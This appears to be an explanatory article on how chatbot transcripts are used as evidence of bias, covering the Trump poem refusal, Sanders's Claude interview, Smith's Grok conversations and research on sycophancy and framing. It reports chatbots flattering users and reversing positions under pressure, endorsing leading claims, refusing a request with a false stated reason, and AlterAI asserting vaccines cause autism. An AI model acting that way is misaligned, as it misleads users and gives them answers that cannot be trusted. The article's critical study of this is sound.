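# Chatbot transcripts as public evidence of model bias

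## What are chatbot transcripts used to prove?

A chatbot transcript is a record of an exchange with an AI chatbot, offered as evidence about the chatbot. It can be a screenshot, a video, a shared link or pasted text. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, politicians, journalists, pastors and health campaigners have published transcripts, usually to show that a chatbot holds some political, religious or moral view, and often that the company behind it put the view there. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an executive order President Trump signed in July 2025, restricts which AI models US agencies may buy and cites three examples of AI behaviour as grounds. In one, a model asserted that a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse.

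In an early and much-copied case, at the end of January 2023, Twitter users asked ChatGPT to write a poem praising Donald Trump and then one praising Joe Biden, then president. ChatGPT refused the Trump poem and wrote the Biden one. The most widely shared tweet used the prompt "write a poem about the positive attributes of Trump", according to Semafor's *ChatGPT’s creators can’t figure out why it won’t talk about Trump*. It drew 29 million views, and Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who had since cut ties with it, replied, "It is a serious concern."

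Many people tried the same request and got the same split. The fact-checking site Snopes reported the split on 31 January. That day, the managing editor of AllSides, a company that rates news outlets for bias, tried the request from a new account, as AllSides' *Biased AI?* recounts. Fox Business reporters confirmed the split in *ChatGPT 'woke bias'*, as did a writer at The College Fix and a user who posted the exchange on OpenAI's forum under the title *Political Bias in ChatGPT*.

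The stated reasons for the refusals differed. The AllSides editor got a reply that Trump was "associated with divisive and controversial actions or statements". Fox's reporters got one that a language model has no political bias, along with an offer of a poem describing Trump's impact objectively. The College Fix's writer got one that ChatGPT could not admire or criticise any political figure, but less than a minute later ChatGPT produced five stanzas admiring Biden, so the stated rule did not cause the refusal.

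Researchers at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, tested a simpler version of the poem request that spring. *The politics of AI* gives their prompt as "Write a poem about" followed by the president's name, with no request for praise. In mid-April, ChatGPT still refused to write about Trump but agreed to write about Biden. By early May, it would write about both.

People drew varied conclusions from much the same evidence. AllSides inferred a bias in favour of Biden, but admitted that two names make a tiny sample. Laura Ingraham showed the two answers on Fox News and, as The Daily Beast reported, spoke of growing concern that somebody was manipulating ChatGPT into being "simply another tool of the Left". The commentator Alexander Zubatov told Semafor that someone seemed to have "their thumb on the scale".

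### The forms a transcript takes

People shared the poem mostly as a screenshot of one question and one answer. Screenshots are easy to fake, and they leave out any earlier messages in the conversation.

A filmed interview looks more like testimony. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders published a nine-minute video in which he questioned Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, about privacy and the AI industry. Writing, Rhetoric, and AI's *Bernie Sanders, “I spoke to AI agent Claude”* (2026) notes that Claude replied aloud in a woman's voice, and IBTimes UK reported that Claude reversed its position when Sanders challenged its first answer. The video had over two million views when Techdirt published *Bernie Sanders “Interviewed” A Chatbot To Expose AI’s Secrets* (2026), which objected that a chatbot has no secrets to expose and simply agrees with its questioner. Researchers call this tendency sycophancy.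 Religious users film interviews too. Movieguide's *Here’s What ChatGPT Has to Say About Christianity* describes one in which a pastor, Jonathan Pokluda, asked ChatGPT which religion is most likely to be true, "in one word please", and it answered "Christianity".

Other transcripts come from long advocacy conversations, in which the user argues with a chatbot until it gives ground, then publishes the result as a kind of confession. In *An AI Encounters Its Own Contradictions*, O'Kanu (2025) pressed Claude with articles against vaccination and then asked it to write up the encounter. In the write-up, Claude says it "was trained to shut down inquiry" on the subject. Early in the exchange, O'Kanu had asked for support for work that was accurate "even if against mainstream norms", and had set up the name "Francis" as a cue for that way of answering. Readers see only Claude's essay and a few quoted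 lines, not the whole exchange.

A shared link is better evidence than any of these. The chatbot company hosts a copy of the conversation on its own site, so a reader can see the turns in order and the user cannot easily doctor them. The link still usually omits hidden instructions and anything the chatbot carried over from earlier chats.

Finally, some people put the same question to several chatbots and compare the answers. Miller (2026), in *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform*, reports on screenshots that Musk posted to promote Grok, the chatbot of his company xAI. Asked whether America is on stolen land, ChatGPT and Claude said yes, Gemini said the matter was complex and Grok answered "No". Critics of Grok make such comparisons too. In Scientific American's *Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot Has Started Reciting Climate Denial Talking Points*, a researcher named Dessler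 compares Grok's answers on climate change with those of ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini, which repeat the scientific consensus. Because the other chatbots got the same question, a comparison can show that the question alone didn't force the answer. But such comparisons often show only one answer per chatbot, and few say when the test took place. An exception is NewsBusters' *Woke AI Fights Back, Attacks Trump*, from the Media Research Center, a conservative campaign group, which gives the three days in July 2025 on which its researcher queried seven chatbots.

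### How a chatbot produces an answer

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that takes in text and computes how likely each word or piece of a word in its vocabulary is to come next. OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023) describes two stages that shape those probabilities. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word across a vast amount of internet text. In fine-tuning, human reviewers rate sample answers under guidelines from the company, and the model shifts towards answers like those they rated well. OpenAI does not write an instruction for every possible question, so the model generalises from the rated examples, sometimes in ways nobody intended.

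To write an answer, the software picks one word according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. This partly random choice is called sampling, and the temperature setting controls how random it is. The software raises each probability to the power of one divided by the temperature, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that after a request for a Trump poem the model gives 80% to an opening word that leads into a refusal and 20% to one that leads into a poem. At temperature 1, one user in five gets a poem. At temperature 0.5 the split becomes about 94 to 6, and at temperature 2 about 67 to 33.

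The first words a chatbot picks strongly affect the rest of its reply, because each word becomes part of the input for the words that follow. A reply that starts with "I'm sorry, but" is unlikely to go on to include the sonnet the user requested. Two people can therefore send the same prompt to the same model at the same time and get screenshots that show opposite results, without either of them cheating.

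The user's question is also only part of the model's input. The input begins with the system prompt, instructions from the company that users normally cannot see. In December 2023, one of the scholars Conitzer and Leben coaxed GPT-4 into repeating its system prompt, which included the model's name, the date, the phone app in use and an instruction to keep most replies to a sentence or two. The conversation so far follows the system prompt, and the model rereads it before every reply, so the twentieth answer in an argument about vaccines is a response to everything before it. Some products also have a memory feature, which adds information from the user's earlier conversations.

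This input includes no record of the model's training. When Claude wrote for O'Kanu that it had been trained to avoid a subject, it produced that sentence word by word, like any other, after a long exchange in which the user had suggested exactly that.

Most headlines use one name for the model, the interface and the API. The model is the program that computes the probabilities. The interface is the app or website, with its system prompt, memory and perhaps web search. The API is a programming connection that most researchers use to send questions to the model, often without the app's instructions. One product can also offer several models. In April 2023, the free ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5 and the paid version offered GPT-4. When the Brookings researchers submitted the statement that using the SAT for college admissions is racially discriminatory, GPT-3.5 returned "Support" and GPT-4 returned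 "Not support".

### Four claims, from weak to strong

Someone who publishes a transcript may be making any of four claims. An occurrence claim is that the chatbot gave this answer. A tendency claim is that it usually answers this way. A lean claim is that its answers across many topics favour one side. A cause claim is that a particular act or intention of the maker produced the result. People used the poem screenshots as evidence for all four, but the screenshots are much stronger evidence for some than for others.

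ChatGPT almost certainly refused the one poem and wrote the other. A stranger's re-run cannot prove that the original screenshot is authentic, but many re-runs have produced the same result. Other viral answers from the same weeks were harder to reproduce. The Daily Mail had reported that ChatGPT defined a woman in terms of gender identity, but when Fox Business tried the question, ChatGPT first disclaimed any personal opinions and then defined a woman as "an adult human female". The Mail's answer may well be genuine despite the different result.

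Establishing a tendency requires repeated runs with both names and a count of the results. Call the chance of a refusal *p* for Trump and *q* for Biden. The chance that one pair of requests produces a refusal for Trump and a poem for Biden is *p*(1 − *q*). If ChatGPT treated the two names alike, so that *p* equals *q*, this chance could not exceed one in four. A single screenshot is therefore weak evidence of unequal treatment. Five independent testers all getting this split would be stronger evidence, since equal treatment would produce that at most once in about a thousand tries. This calculation somewhat overstates the evidence, because users who received two poems had little reason to post them. Still, Snopes and AllSides were checking a rumour and could have published either result, so the tendency looks real.

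The refusal was also temporary, though it is unclear how long it lasted. Thapa (2023) wrote on 3 February, in *I asked ChatGPT to write a poem on Narendra Modi*, that the problem had already been fixed, but Brookings got the refusal again in April. The fix may have been partial, or Thapa may have just happened not to get a refusal. A claim that a chatbot tends to respond in a certain way needs a date and a named version of the product, as well as a count.

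Poems about Trump and Biden can't establish that a model has a political lean, however many are collected, because a model might refuse to praise Trump and still give conservative answers on tax. Swapping the two names in a different task broadens the evidence a little. The GDELT Project asked ChatGPT about a news summary after adding a line that attributed its content to a public figure. When the line named Biden, ChatGPT replied that it had no record of him conveying the information, but when it named Trump, ChatGPT used labels such as "false and fabricated". This suggests that the difference in treatment wasn't limited to poetry, though the finding is still only about Trump. Establishing a lean requires testing many political issues, with statements on both sides of each. Brookings began to do this. ChatGPT supported the statement that raising taxes on high earners would benefit society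 and rejected its opposite, and it followed the same pattern on abortion access, single-payer healthcare and a ban on semi-automatic weapons. The researchers saw a clear left-leaning bias in many of the answers. People who called ChatGPT left-leaning in early 2023 therefore had evidence for the claim, but the poem was only a small part of that evidence.

Cause is the hardest claim to prove. OpenAI built the model, so in one sense it caused the refusal, and a useful claim about cause has to specify which of its actions was responsible. Critics accused OpenAI staff both of deliberately installing guardrails against certain questions and of programming the answers to skew left, and Semafor treated these as separate accusations. People at OpenAI told Semafor that no training or rule had ever targeted Trump and that they could not explain the refusal. One possibility was that reviewers had given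 low ratings to incendiary text of every kind, and that the model had learned to associate such text with Trump's name because the two often appear together online.

OpenAI's published guidelines are consistent with the view that the bias was accidental. In them, OpenAI told reviewers not to favour any political group. According to The Verge's *As conservatives criticize ‘woke AI,’ here are ChatGPT’s rules*, the guidelines also listed an argument for using more fossil fuels as an example of a request ChatGPT should fulfil, and Fox Business had found ChatGPT refusing that request. However, OpenAI released only a portion of the guidelines, and did so after it had been accused of bias.

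The evidence needed to settle why a model gives biased answers is mostly inside the company: training data, reviewers' ratings, internal messages, and tests of the model before and after a given change. A non-profit told six chatbots to rank the last five presidents on antisemitism, and three of them, including Microsoft's Copilot, placed Trump last. Bailey (2025), then attorney general of Missouri, wrote to Microsoft calling the results "openly biased". That was a hasty conclusion to draw from one question, but his letter also requested the documents behind the design, which are the right kind of evidence.

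Occasionally a chatbot's maker publicly provides evidence of what caused an answer. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* recounts one such case from July 2025, when Grok named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Musk apologised for the "idiotic response" and promised a fix by morning. The next day he released a version that answered "sub-replacement fertility rates". His stated intention, followed by the matching change, is far stronger evidence of cause than anything in the poem case.

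### What it can mean for a model to hold a view

Many transcripts come with a claim about the chatbot's mind. MRC Free Speech America (2026), part of the Media Research Center, asked Google's and Meta's chatbots "When did he lie to the media?" Both gave answers about Trump, and the group quoted its vice president saying that the two companies' AI "hate" the president. This claim can be tested without deciding whether a language model can hate anyone. In testable terms, a model holds a view if its answers favor the same side of a question across repeated runs and different fair wordings, and reverse when the statement is reversed.

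Many apparent views fail this test. In the Brookings experiments, ChatGPT answered "Not support" both to the statement that a universal basic income would be good policy and to the statement that it would be bad policy. A screenshot of either answer alone would have suggested a position that ChatGPT did not have. Answers can also vary between runs of the same question. GPT-4 sometimes returned "Support" and sometimes "Not support" on whether prosecutors should pursue people arrested for shoplifting.

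The problem persists in later models. When Brookings gave two political quizzes to seven chatbots in 2025, Grok had moved to the right on one but scored as an "establishment liberal" on the other. Arya, a chatbot that the social network Gab built to be conservative, scored firmly on the right in both, yet its answers differed between runs on 42.5% of the questions. A chatbot can therefore have a real political lean even when many of its individual answers are unstable.

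The poem refusal does fairly well by this standard. It recurred across several wordings and many users over a period of months, so it is fair to say that ChatGPT in early 2023 was disposed to refuse praise of Trump. That disposition could reflect a bias against Trump, but a general tendency to avoid names that attract abuse online would have produced the same screenshots. Requests for poems about other politicians, left and right, who attract comparable abuse could distinguish the two explanations. AllSides tried a few more names but still could not work out which ones ChatGPT would refuse.

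## How much of the answer comes from the question?

The request for a Trump poem was short, and testers could repeat it with Biden's name instead. An interview or a long argument gives the chatbot much more information about who the user is, what they believe, and which of its earlier answers they disliked. Sycophancy, the tendency to say what the user seems to want, can make the chatbot fit its answer to any of these cues. The transcript may then mostly restate the user's opinion.

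### Why training on approval rewards agreement

Companies commonly fine-tune chatbots using reviewers' ratings, through a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Reviewers choose between two answers to the same prompt, and the company uses many such choices to train a second program, called a reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer. The company then adjusts the chatbot to make answers with high predicted scores more likely.

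If people tend to choose answers that agree with the user, the reward model learns to score agreement highly, and the chatbot learns to agree. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts that Sharma and colleagues found this tendency in preference data from Anthropic in 2024. People were more likely to choose answers that matched the user's beliefs.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training amplifies such a preference. In a simplified version of their result, the model endorses a user's mistaken belief with probability *p* before this stage of training, and all agreeing answers score higher than all corrections by the same margin. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by a factor *k*, which is *e* raised to the power of the margin times the strength of the training. The new probability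 of agreement is *pk* / (*pk* + 1 − *p*). With *k* = 3 (an invented value), a model that agreed 30% of the time before training agrees 56% of the time afterward, but one that agreed 2% of the time rises only to 6%. So a model should be hard to push on basic facts, where its answers are already settled, and easier to push on contested political questions.

This bias towards agreement does not necessarily favour either political side. If raters reward agreement both with users who call climate change a hoax and with users who call it an emergency, the resulting chatbot will tend to agree with both.

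Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models favour agreement with a user's wrong belief. They added such a belief to factual questions, then generated and scored 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections per prompt. Agreement got the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. On the rest, the correction scored higher, and optimising for the reward made the model less sycophantic. The reward models behind ChatGPT or Claude may behave differently, but commercial products have also been sycophantic. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update because it had made the model excessively flattering.

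### What moves an answer, and how far

Loaded words alone can change a chatbot's answer. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models with questions on ten political topics, in versions for the US, the UK and Australia. One experiment swapped only the contested terms, such as "illegal immigrants" for "undocumented migrants", and the average answer moved by 0.74 points on a five-point scale. Another experiment built an assumption into the question, for example that immigration strains public services or that it helps the economy grow. The average gap was 1.14 points, though some of it may come from models discussing the assumption without changing their position on policy.

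Most of these shifts changed the strength of an answer but not its side. Swapping the terms reversed the side a model supported in 16.9% of pairs for seven open-weight models (which anyone can download) and in 4.2% for three commercial ones. The commercial models differed widely on multiple-choice questions, where GPT-6 Luna switched sides in 20.9% of pairs, and Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in less than 1%.

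A stated political identity can have a larger effect. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave six models 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ sharply. With no introduction, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats on 70 to 77% of questions. When the prompt began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view", that share fell to between 14 and 43%, depending on the model. The same line with "progressive Democrat" raised it to between 85 and 93%.

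Törnberg and Schimmel suggest that the result is lopsided because the models may already treat a bare survey question as coming from a left-leaning asker. When asked which option the asker wanted to hear, the models picked the Democratic one 75% of the time. But a model that would choose the Democratic option might name it for that reason alone. The models also had less room to move left than right. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found the opposite imbalance for wording, with phrasing from the more liberal side moving answers further from the baseline than phrasing from the other side.

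A user's identity and opinion can affect a model's replies separately, and models differ in which has more effect. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models to comment on short news items and scored the replies from −10 (left) to +10 (right). Llama 3.3 70B's replies shifted by 10.3 points between left-wing and right-wing opinions, but by only 4.6 between left-wing and right-wing identity labels. Kimi K2.5's replies shifted by 15.8 points in the direction of the label and slightly against the stated opinion. The prompts with labels told the model that it was writing for a user with that background, which invites some tailoring, so the label effects may be larger than in ordinary use.

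Tailoring to identity was also harder to spot. The share of replies that treated one position as the only defensible one rose from 18% to 38% when the user stated an opinion, but only to 30% when the prompt gave an identity label. A reader who sees a fairly balanced reply may not suspect that the user's profile shaped it. Earlier chats can matter too. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) studied real users' conversations and found that such context often makes models more sycophantic, which is a reason to ask whether a chatbot's memory feature was on.

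Pushback can change a model's answer even when the user gives no argument. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Laban and colleagues that adding "Are you sure?" could make models abandon correct answers. It also cites a 2025 study by Kaur in which the strength of the user's argument made a difference.

Some leading questions reduce agreement, however. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked 106 models to confirm everyday choices, such as a cat's name, with only a yes or a no. Asking "Luna is the better choice, right?" instead of "Is Luna the better choice?" lowered agreement by 7 points on average. Older models tended to agree more under that wording and newer ones less. But when the user wrote "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?", agreement rose by 24 points on average, and it rose in 105 of the 106 models. The newer models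 still deferred to what users wanted when users said they had already chosen.

### Senator Sanders and Claude

Senator Sanders's video with Claude, published on 19 March 2026, contains several of these cues. RedState's *‘Old Man Yells at Claude’* quotes him opening with his name and title. He then asked how much of the data gathered by AI gets used, and "what would surprise the American people" about the way companies obtain it. The question assumes that AI does the collecting and that the facts are surprising. Claude accepted both assumptions and strengthened the second, replying that this "would probably shock most Americans". It described companies tracking people's browsing, location and purchases. Claude also used Sanders's title, beginning its answer with "Money, Senator" when he asked for the purpose.

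Techdirt objected that this describes data brokers and advertising firms, whereas Anthropic earns its money from subscriptions and API access. Sanders could have asked which companies collect personal data and what each does with it, which would have invited Claude to draw that distinction.

Midway through, Sanders asked whether there should be a moratorium on AI data centres, a policy he already publicly supported. In a statement that February, his Senate office quoted him as saying he had proposed one months earlier. Yet Claude first answered that a moratorium would buy time, but that "the more targeted approach might be stronger", meaning strict rules on consent, data use and deletion. So his name and the loaded opening had not been enough to produce an endorsement.

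Sanders replied that Claude might be right about the better approach, but that AI companies were spending hundreds of millions of dollars on politics to prevent such safeguards. He asked whether a moratorium made sense given that spending. Claude answered, "You're absolutely right, Senator. I was being naive about the political reality." It now called a moratorium "a pragmatic response".

Mike Masnick of Techdirt calls this a plain case of sycophancy, in which Claude reversed itself because a human told it to. That is a little unfair to Sanders, who gave a reason that had some basis in fact. IBTimes UK points to a $100 million political fund announced by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and to another from Meta worth tens of millions. A human adviser might also change a recommendation after hearing that the preferred option could not pass.

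Still, the reversal looks more like deference than reasoning. If the industry can block rules on consent, it can presumably also block a moratorium on its own construction, so the argument gives no clear reason to prefer the moratorium. Claude did not raise this problem. It also dismissed its own balanced answer as naive, a word Sanders had not used.

A better test would replay the conversation up to Claude's first answer many times, replying each time with a bare "I disagree", a good argument for the moratorium, or an equally good argument against it. A model that was weighing reasons would respond to the arguments and mostly ignore the bare disagreement. *AfriSyCo* (2026) describes an existing benchmark, SycoBench-600, that scores models separately on resisting misleading pressure and on accepting genuine corrections.

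None of this makes Claude's statements about privacy false. The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders’s New, Necessary, Bold Act* describes the video as trying to dramatise the technology by having the bot explain its own powers, and for that purpose the answers needed only to be accurate. The security expert Schneier (2026), in *Sen. Sanders Talks to Claude About AI and Privacy*, judged Claude "actually pretty good on the issues". He based that verdict on his own knowledge of privacy, so it would be just as sound if a Senate aide had written Claude's lines. The conservative site RedState similarly argued that the concerns about data collection don't become any truer because Claude repeats them.

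### Two counter-tests

The day after the video came out, an X user named Will Manidis reported asking Claude the question as Sanders and then as Trump. According to Gizmodo, Claude told "Sanders" about data collection on a huge scale, but told "Trump" that the collection was mostly harmless and that the real issue was Clearview, a facial recognition company.

This is a mirrored pair, two prompts that are identical except for the person named. It's a better design than Sanders's own because it can show what difference the name makes. But Gizmodo does not report how many times Manidis ran each version. Sampling could make any two answers differ, and someone who got two similar answers would have had little reason to post them. On its own, the pair shows only that Claude once gave two different answers. The larger experiments make it plausible that the name was responsible. Macmillan-Scott and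 colleagues found a gap of 0.61 points on their five-point scale between Claude Haiku 5.5's answers to users described as liberal and those described as conservative.

Masnick ran the other counter-test himself. He told Claude he was writing an article and wanted to show how silly the Sanders interview was, then interviewed it about the video. When he asked whether the questions had shaped the alarming answers, Claude replied, "Almost certainly, yes." It also defended Anthropic's business model and called the moratorium exchange "the most revealing part of the whole video".

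Masnick followed good practice by disclosing his priming, printing the full exchange, and telling readers to trust it no more than they trusted Sanders's video. But his interview is a single conversation, and it differs from Sanders's in topic, wording and declared purpose all at once, so readers can't tell which difference mattered.

Masnick asked Claude about the moment when Sanders told it that it was "being naive", but Sanders hadn't said that. In the exchange Masnick quotes, Sanders granted that Claude might be right, and Claude brought up the word "naive" itself. Claude didn't correct Masnick's mistake and went on to sum up Sanders's reply as "wrong answer, try again".

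Masnick concludes that a chatbot is "a mirror, not a source" and that Claude will agree with its user whenever it can. The experiments support the weaker claim that users' cues often shift answers, sometimes by a lot. Claude Haiku 5.5 almost never changed sides in response to loaded terms, and Claude's first answer on the moratorium was not the one Sanders wanted.

### Calvin Smith's rules for Grok

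Calvin Smith, who directs the Canadian branch of the creationist ministry Answers in Genesis, published a video of a conversation with Grok 4 in which it affirmed that life must have an intelligent designer. The video was circulating by late July 2025. Christian Daily's *Apologist’s Grok 4 AI 'origin of life' experiment highlights contrast* reports that he began by telling Grok to use "strict logic, mathematical probability, and observational science", and to set aside ideology, materialism and scientific consensus unless they fitted those criteria.

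Although the rules sound neutral, they let Grok discount the consensus among biologists, which is partly a summary of evidence that one person cannot check in an afternoon. They also put weight on probability calculations, which depend entirely on the process one assumes. Smith asked for the chance that a working gene of about 1,000 DNA letters could arise randomly through mutation. Grok's answer, one in 10⁶⁰⁰, came from the assumption in the question. It is roughly the chance of drawing one exact sequence in a single blind try, since four possible letters at each position give 4¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰², possible sequences. Evolutionary biology proposes a different process, in which many sequences can do a given job, new genes often begin as copies of old ones, and selection keeps partial improvements.

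Grok's answer also wasn't especially rigorous. It compared odds of one in 10⁶⁰⁰ to the odds of finding one particular grain of sand among all the beaches on Earth. Those beaches probably hold around 10¹⁹ grains, so the comparison is off by more than 500 orders of magnitude.

From there Smith asked mostly yes-or-no questions. Grok answered yes when asked whether evolution was "mathematically impossible in the real world", whether a directed process required a mind, and whether the God of Western tradition fit the description. It also agreed that denying a designer would be "irrational" and "foolish", and that Psalm 14, which calls the atheist a fool, matched its assessment. Each "yes" became part of the input for the next question, and the yes-or-no format (a kind of forced choice) left little room for an objection.

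*Geology Principles and Fossilization*, Coconote's machine transcript of another episode, shows the method in more detail. Grok starts with the textbook account of slow sedimentation. Smith asks whether a fossil needs rapid burial, and Grok agrees that it does. He then asks whether every fossil therefore came from a rapid event, and Grok agrees again. Some questions later, Grok says mainstream geology "has no validity". Nobody in the conversation points out that a river flood can bury a fish in an hour while the rock layers around it take millions of years to build up. The argument works only if the rapid burial of one animal means that the whole rock record formed rapidly.

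In the origin-of-life video, Smith then asked Grok to answer as it would for a first-time user without his rules. Grok now gave the scientific consensus that life probably arose from self-replicating molecules and diversified by natural selection.

Smith deserves credit for including this second answer, which many advocates would have cut. He called the exercise an educational experiment, said it wasn't meant to prove Grok's science accurate, and invited viewers to run the questions themselves. He said the point was that instructions and framing change a chatbot's answers, and the video does illustrate that. But WFLA's *What Does AI Think About God?* (2025) noted that the video's title claimed Smith had convinced Grok that God is real, and Real Vida Ministries' *AI* (2026) promoted the conversations as "astounding admissions".

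The comparison does not isolate the effect of the rules, though. Grok had the rules and a long chain of leading questions in the first part, then one open question without the rules in the second, all in the same conversation. A cleaner test would ask the open question with the rules and the chain without them, each in a fresh conversation. An evolutionary biologist could also write an opposing chain under the same rules. If Grok said yes to every question in that chain too, its agreement with Smith would be very weak evidence of whether Smith or the biologist was right.

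Even a simple instruction can affect a chatbot's answers. When Fu and colleagues gave five models a political persona to play, the persona accounted for about 11% to 25% of the variation in how left- or right-leaning the replies were. But it barely changed how much a user's own cues shifted the replies. Telling a chatbot to be strictly logical might not protect it from a leading question either.

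### Steve Kirsch and AlterAI

Sometimes the product leans the same way as the question. On 1 April 2026 Steve Kirsch, an entrepreneur who campaigns against vaccines, challenged doctors to take the entire US childhood vaccine schedule in one sitting. He published AlterAI's analysis of his argument. AlterAI, a chatbot marketed as unbiased and independent, called his post "powerful" and his reasoning "razor sharp".

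So far this resembles the Sanders reversal. Kirsch had supplied his own argument, and a sycophantic model of any leaning might have praised it. A plain question was needed to separate sycophancy from bias. In Science-Based Medicine, the surgeon David Gorski asked AlterAI whether vaccines cause autism. It told him that there was "compelling biological and epidemiological evidence" that they do in some children. Gorski replied that no such evidence exists. Vaccines Today's *Vaccine information* reports that the much older GPT-4, when asked nearly the same question, had answered that there was no credible evidence of a link.

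Gorski's question didn't hint at the answer he wanted, so sycophancy is a poor explanation for the reply. He quotes only one such answer and asks readers to take his word for it, but he says his other tests pointed the same way. This is modest evidence that AlterAI leans against vaccines. The cause is less clear. Gorski suspects that AlterAI is a "wrapper", a service that passes questions to other companies' models. If so, hidden instructions could produce the slant.

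In Kirsch's case, a plain question got much the same answer as a leading one, but in Smith's, an open question got the opposite answer. Anyone who publishes a leading conversation can check for this in a minute by also asking a neutral question.

### When a chatbot explains its own bias

Many of these conversations end with the chatbot explaining itself. Grok told Smith that his rules had "forced a deeper analysis", while its default mode reflected widely accepted views. Claude wrote for O'Kanu that training had taught it to shut down inquiry about vaccines, and told Masnick that Sanders had socially pressured it. Such explanations are weak evidence about how a company trained its model, though users often present them as admissions.

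A chatbot can sometimes repeat its system prompt accurately, but its input contains no record of its training. It can still describe its training by drawing on what people have written about chatbots in general, and that description may be correct. In that case the evidence is in those writings, which a reader would do better to consult directly.

Explanations are also as open to sycophancy as any other answer, and each of the three above suits the theory of the person who asked. In the geology episode, Smith mentioned Musk's boast about Grok's PhD-level knowledge and asked whether Grok was just taking its information from posts on X. Grok repeated the boast as a fact about itself, answering that its knowledge was "equivalent to advanced academic expertise across fields as per recent claims". Smith then proposed an analogy in which the scientific consensus was that 2 + 2 = 5, and asked what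 Grok would tell a first-time user. Grok replied that it would probably say 5. The video opens with this line, although Smith's analogy had supplied the answer.

A chatbot's explanation can be wrong even if nobody suggested it. When ChatGPT refused to write the Trump poem for The College Fix's writer, the rule it gave as its reason was wrong.

Törnberg and Schimmel's experiment suggests a better use for these reports, which is to prompt tests that provide stronger evidence than the reports themselves. They warn that a model's account of itself can differ from the computations that produce its answers, so they treat the account as one more piece of behaviour to explain. When asked to describe the person behind a bare survey question, the models they tested named a researcher, pollster or academic in 94% of replies. The experimenters could compare this with the models' answers when the prompt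 introduced the asker as a university researcher. The answers hardly changed, as one would expect if the models had been treating the asker as a researcher all along. One would also expect this if the models ignored every introduction without a political label, so the question remains open.

An easy way to check a chatbot's supposed confession of bias is to start a new conversation and ask it, just as insistently, why its maker biased it in the opposite direction. If it confesses to that too, neither confession is strong evidence of bias.

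### Real users ask leading questions too

A good reply to all this is that ordinary people don't talk like pollsters. They use their own side's words, mention who they are, and argue when they dislike an answer. If Claude changes its answer under pressure from a senator, it probably does so for other people too, and Anthropic is responsible for that. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues make a version of this argument and conclude that tests should measure both a model's initial stance and how far it shifts with the user. OpenAI's test of political bias includes slanted questions.

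This is right, so the Sanders video is evidence of a real fault in Claude. But the fault is a willingness to agree, which is different from favouring one side. Suppose chatbots' answers are scored on a scale where negative is left-wing and positive is right-wing. One chatbot averages −2 with left-wing users and +2 with right-wing users. Another averages −2 with left-wing users and −1 with right-wing users. The first agrees with everybody and has no overall lean, while the second leans left whoever is asking. An interview by a left-wing user would look the same with either chatbot, so we would need the missing interview, by a right-wing user, to tell them apart.

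Comparing against a "neutral" question doesn't fully solve the problem, because neutral wordings also get different answers. Parikh measured the effect of adding "right?" against three neutral wordings. Adding it lowered agreement by 17 points on average compared with "Should I go with Luna?", but by only about 1 point compared with a prompt that named both cats and asked whether Luna was the better choice. The two comparisons used nearly all the same models, and most of the difference came from how often the models had said yes to the neutral question.

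## What do forced choices and rankings measure?

Parikh's models could answer only yes or no, even to the neutral questions. A prompt that permits only set answers is a forced choice, and some of the best-known transcripts depend on one. Pokluda asked ChatGPT to name the most likely religion "in one word please", and Smith got Grok to accept a designer mostly by asking yes-or-no questions. Academic studies of chatbots' politics often use forced choices too, in questionnaires with four or five answer options.

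A one-word answer like "Christianity" fits in a headline, and readers all take it the same way. Three paragraphs on the historical evidence for several religions would need a summary, which people would argue about. Researchers like set answers for much the same reason, since a program can count thousands of them and compare them with people's answers to the same survey.

### What the format removes

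A chatbot may answer an open political question with a refusal, arguments from both sides, or agreement with reservations. A forced choice rules out these answers, which can be most of what the model would otherwise write. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a model gives a balanced answer to an open question 90% of the time, agrees 7% of the time and disagrees 3% of the time. If forcing a choice only removed the balanced answers, the model would agree 70% of the time and disagree 30% of the time. At temperature zero, where the software always picks the likeliest option, readers would see the model agree every time, even though it agrees in only 7% of its answers to the open question.

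In practice the order to choose is itself part of the input, so it can change the split as well as rescale it.

A ranking always puts somebody last, however small the differences. A model that would rate five presidents between 6.8 and 7.1 out of ten, if asked about each separately, still has to put one first and one fifth when asked to rank them. The prompt behind the Missouri attorney general's letter to Microsoft asked for a ranking of this kind. A question with a superlative also asks for a ranking, but the answer shows only first place, as when Grok named "misinformation" as the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Asking for separate ratings, with the names in several different orders and an option to decline, would show whether there was any real difference between top and bottom.

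Agree-or-disagree statements have a different weakness, because a respondent may tend to agree with whatever it reads. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues collected free-text answers alongside their five-point ones partly for this reason. They cite a study that found this human habit in models, while *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) cites one that found no human-like bias of this sort, though the models did react to wording changes that don't affect people. Submitting each statement along with its opposite, as Brookings did, would expose such a habit.

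### The 2023 dispute over ChatGPT's politics

The best-known academic claim that ChatGPT leans left came from a forced-choice test. *More human than human* (Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rodrigues, 2023) used the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire of 62 statements such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Respondents choose between strongly disagree, disagree, agree and strongly agree, with no middle option. The test then places them on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian.

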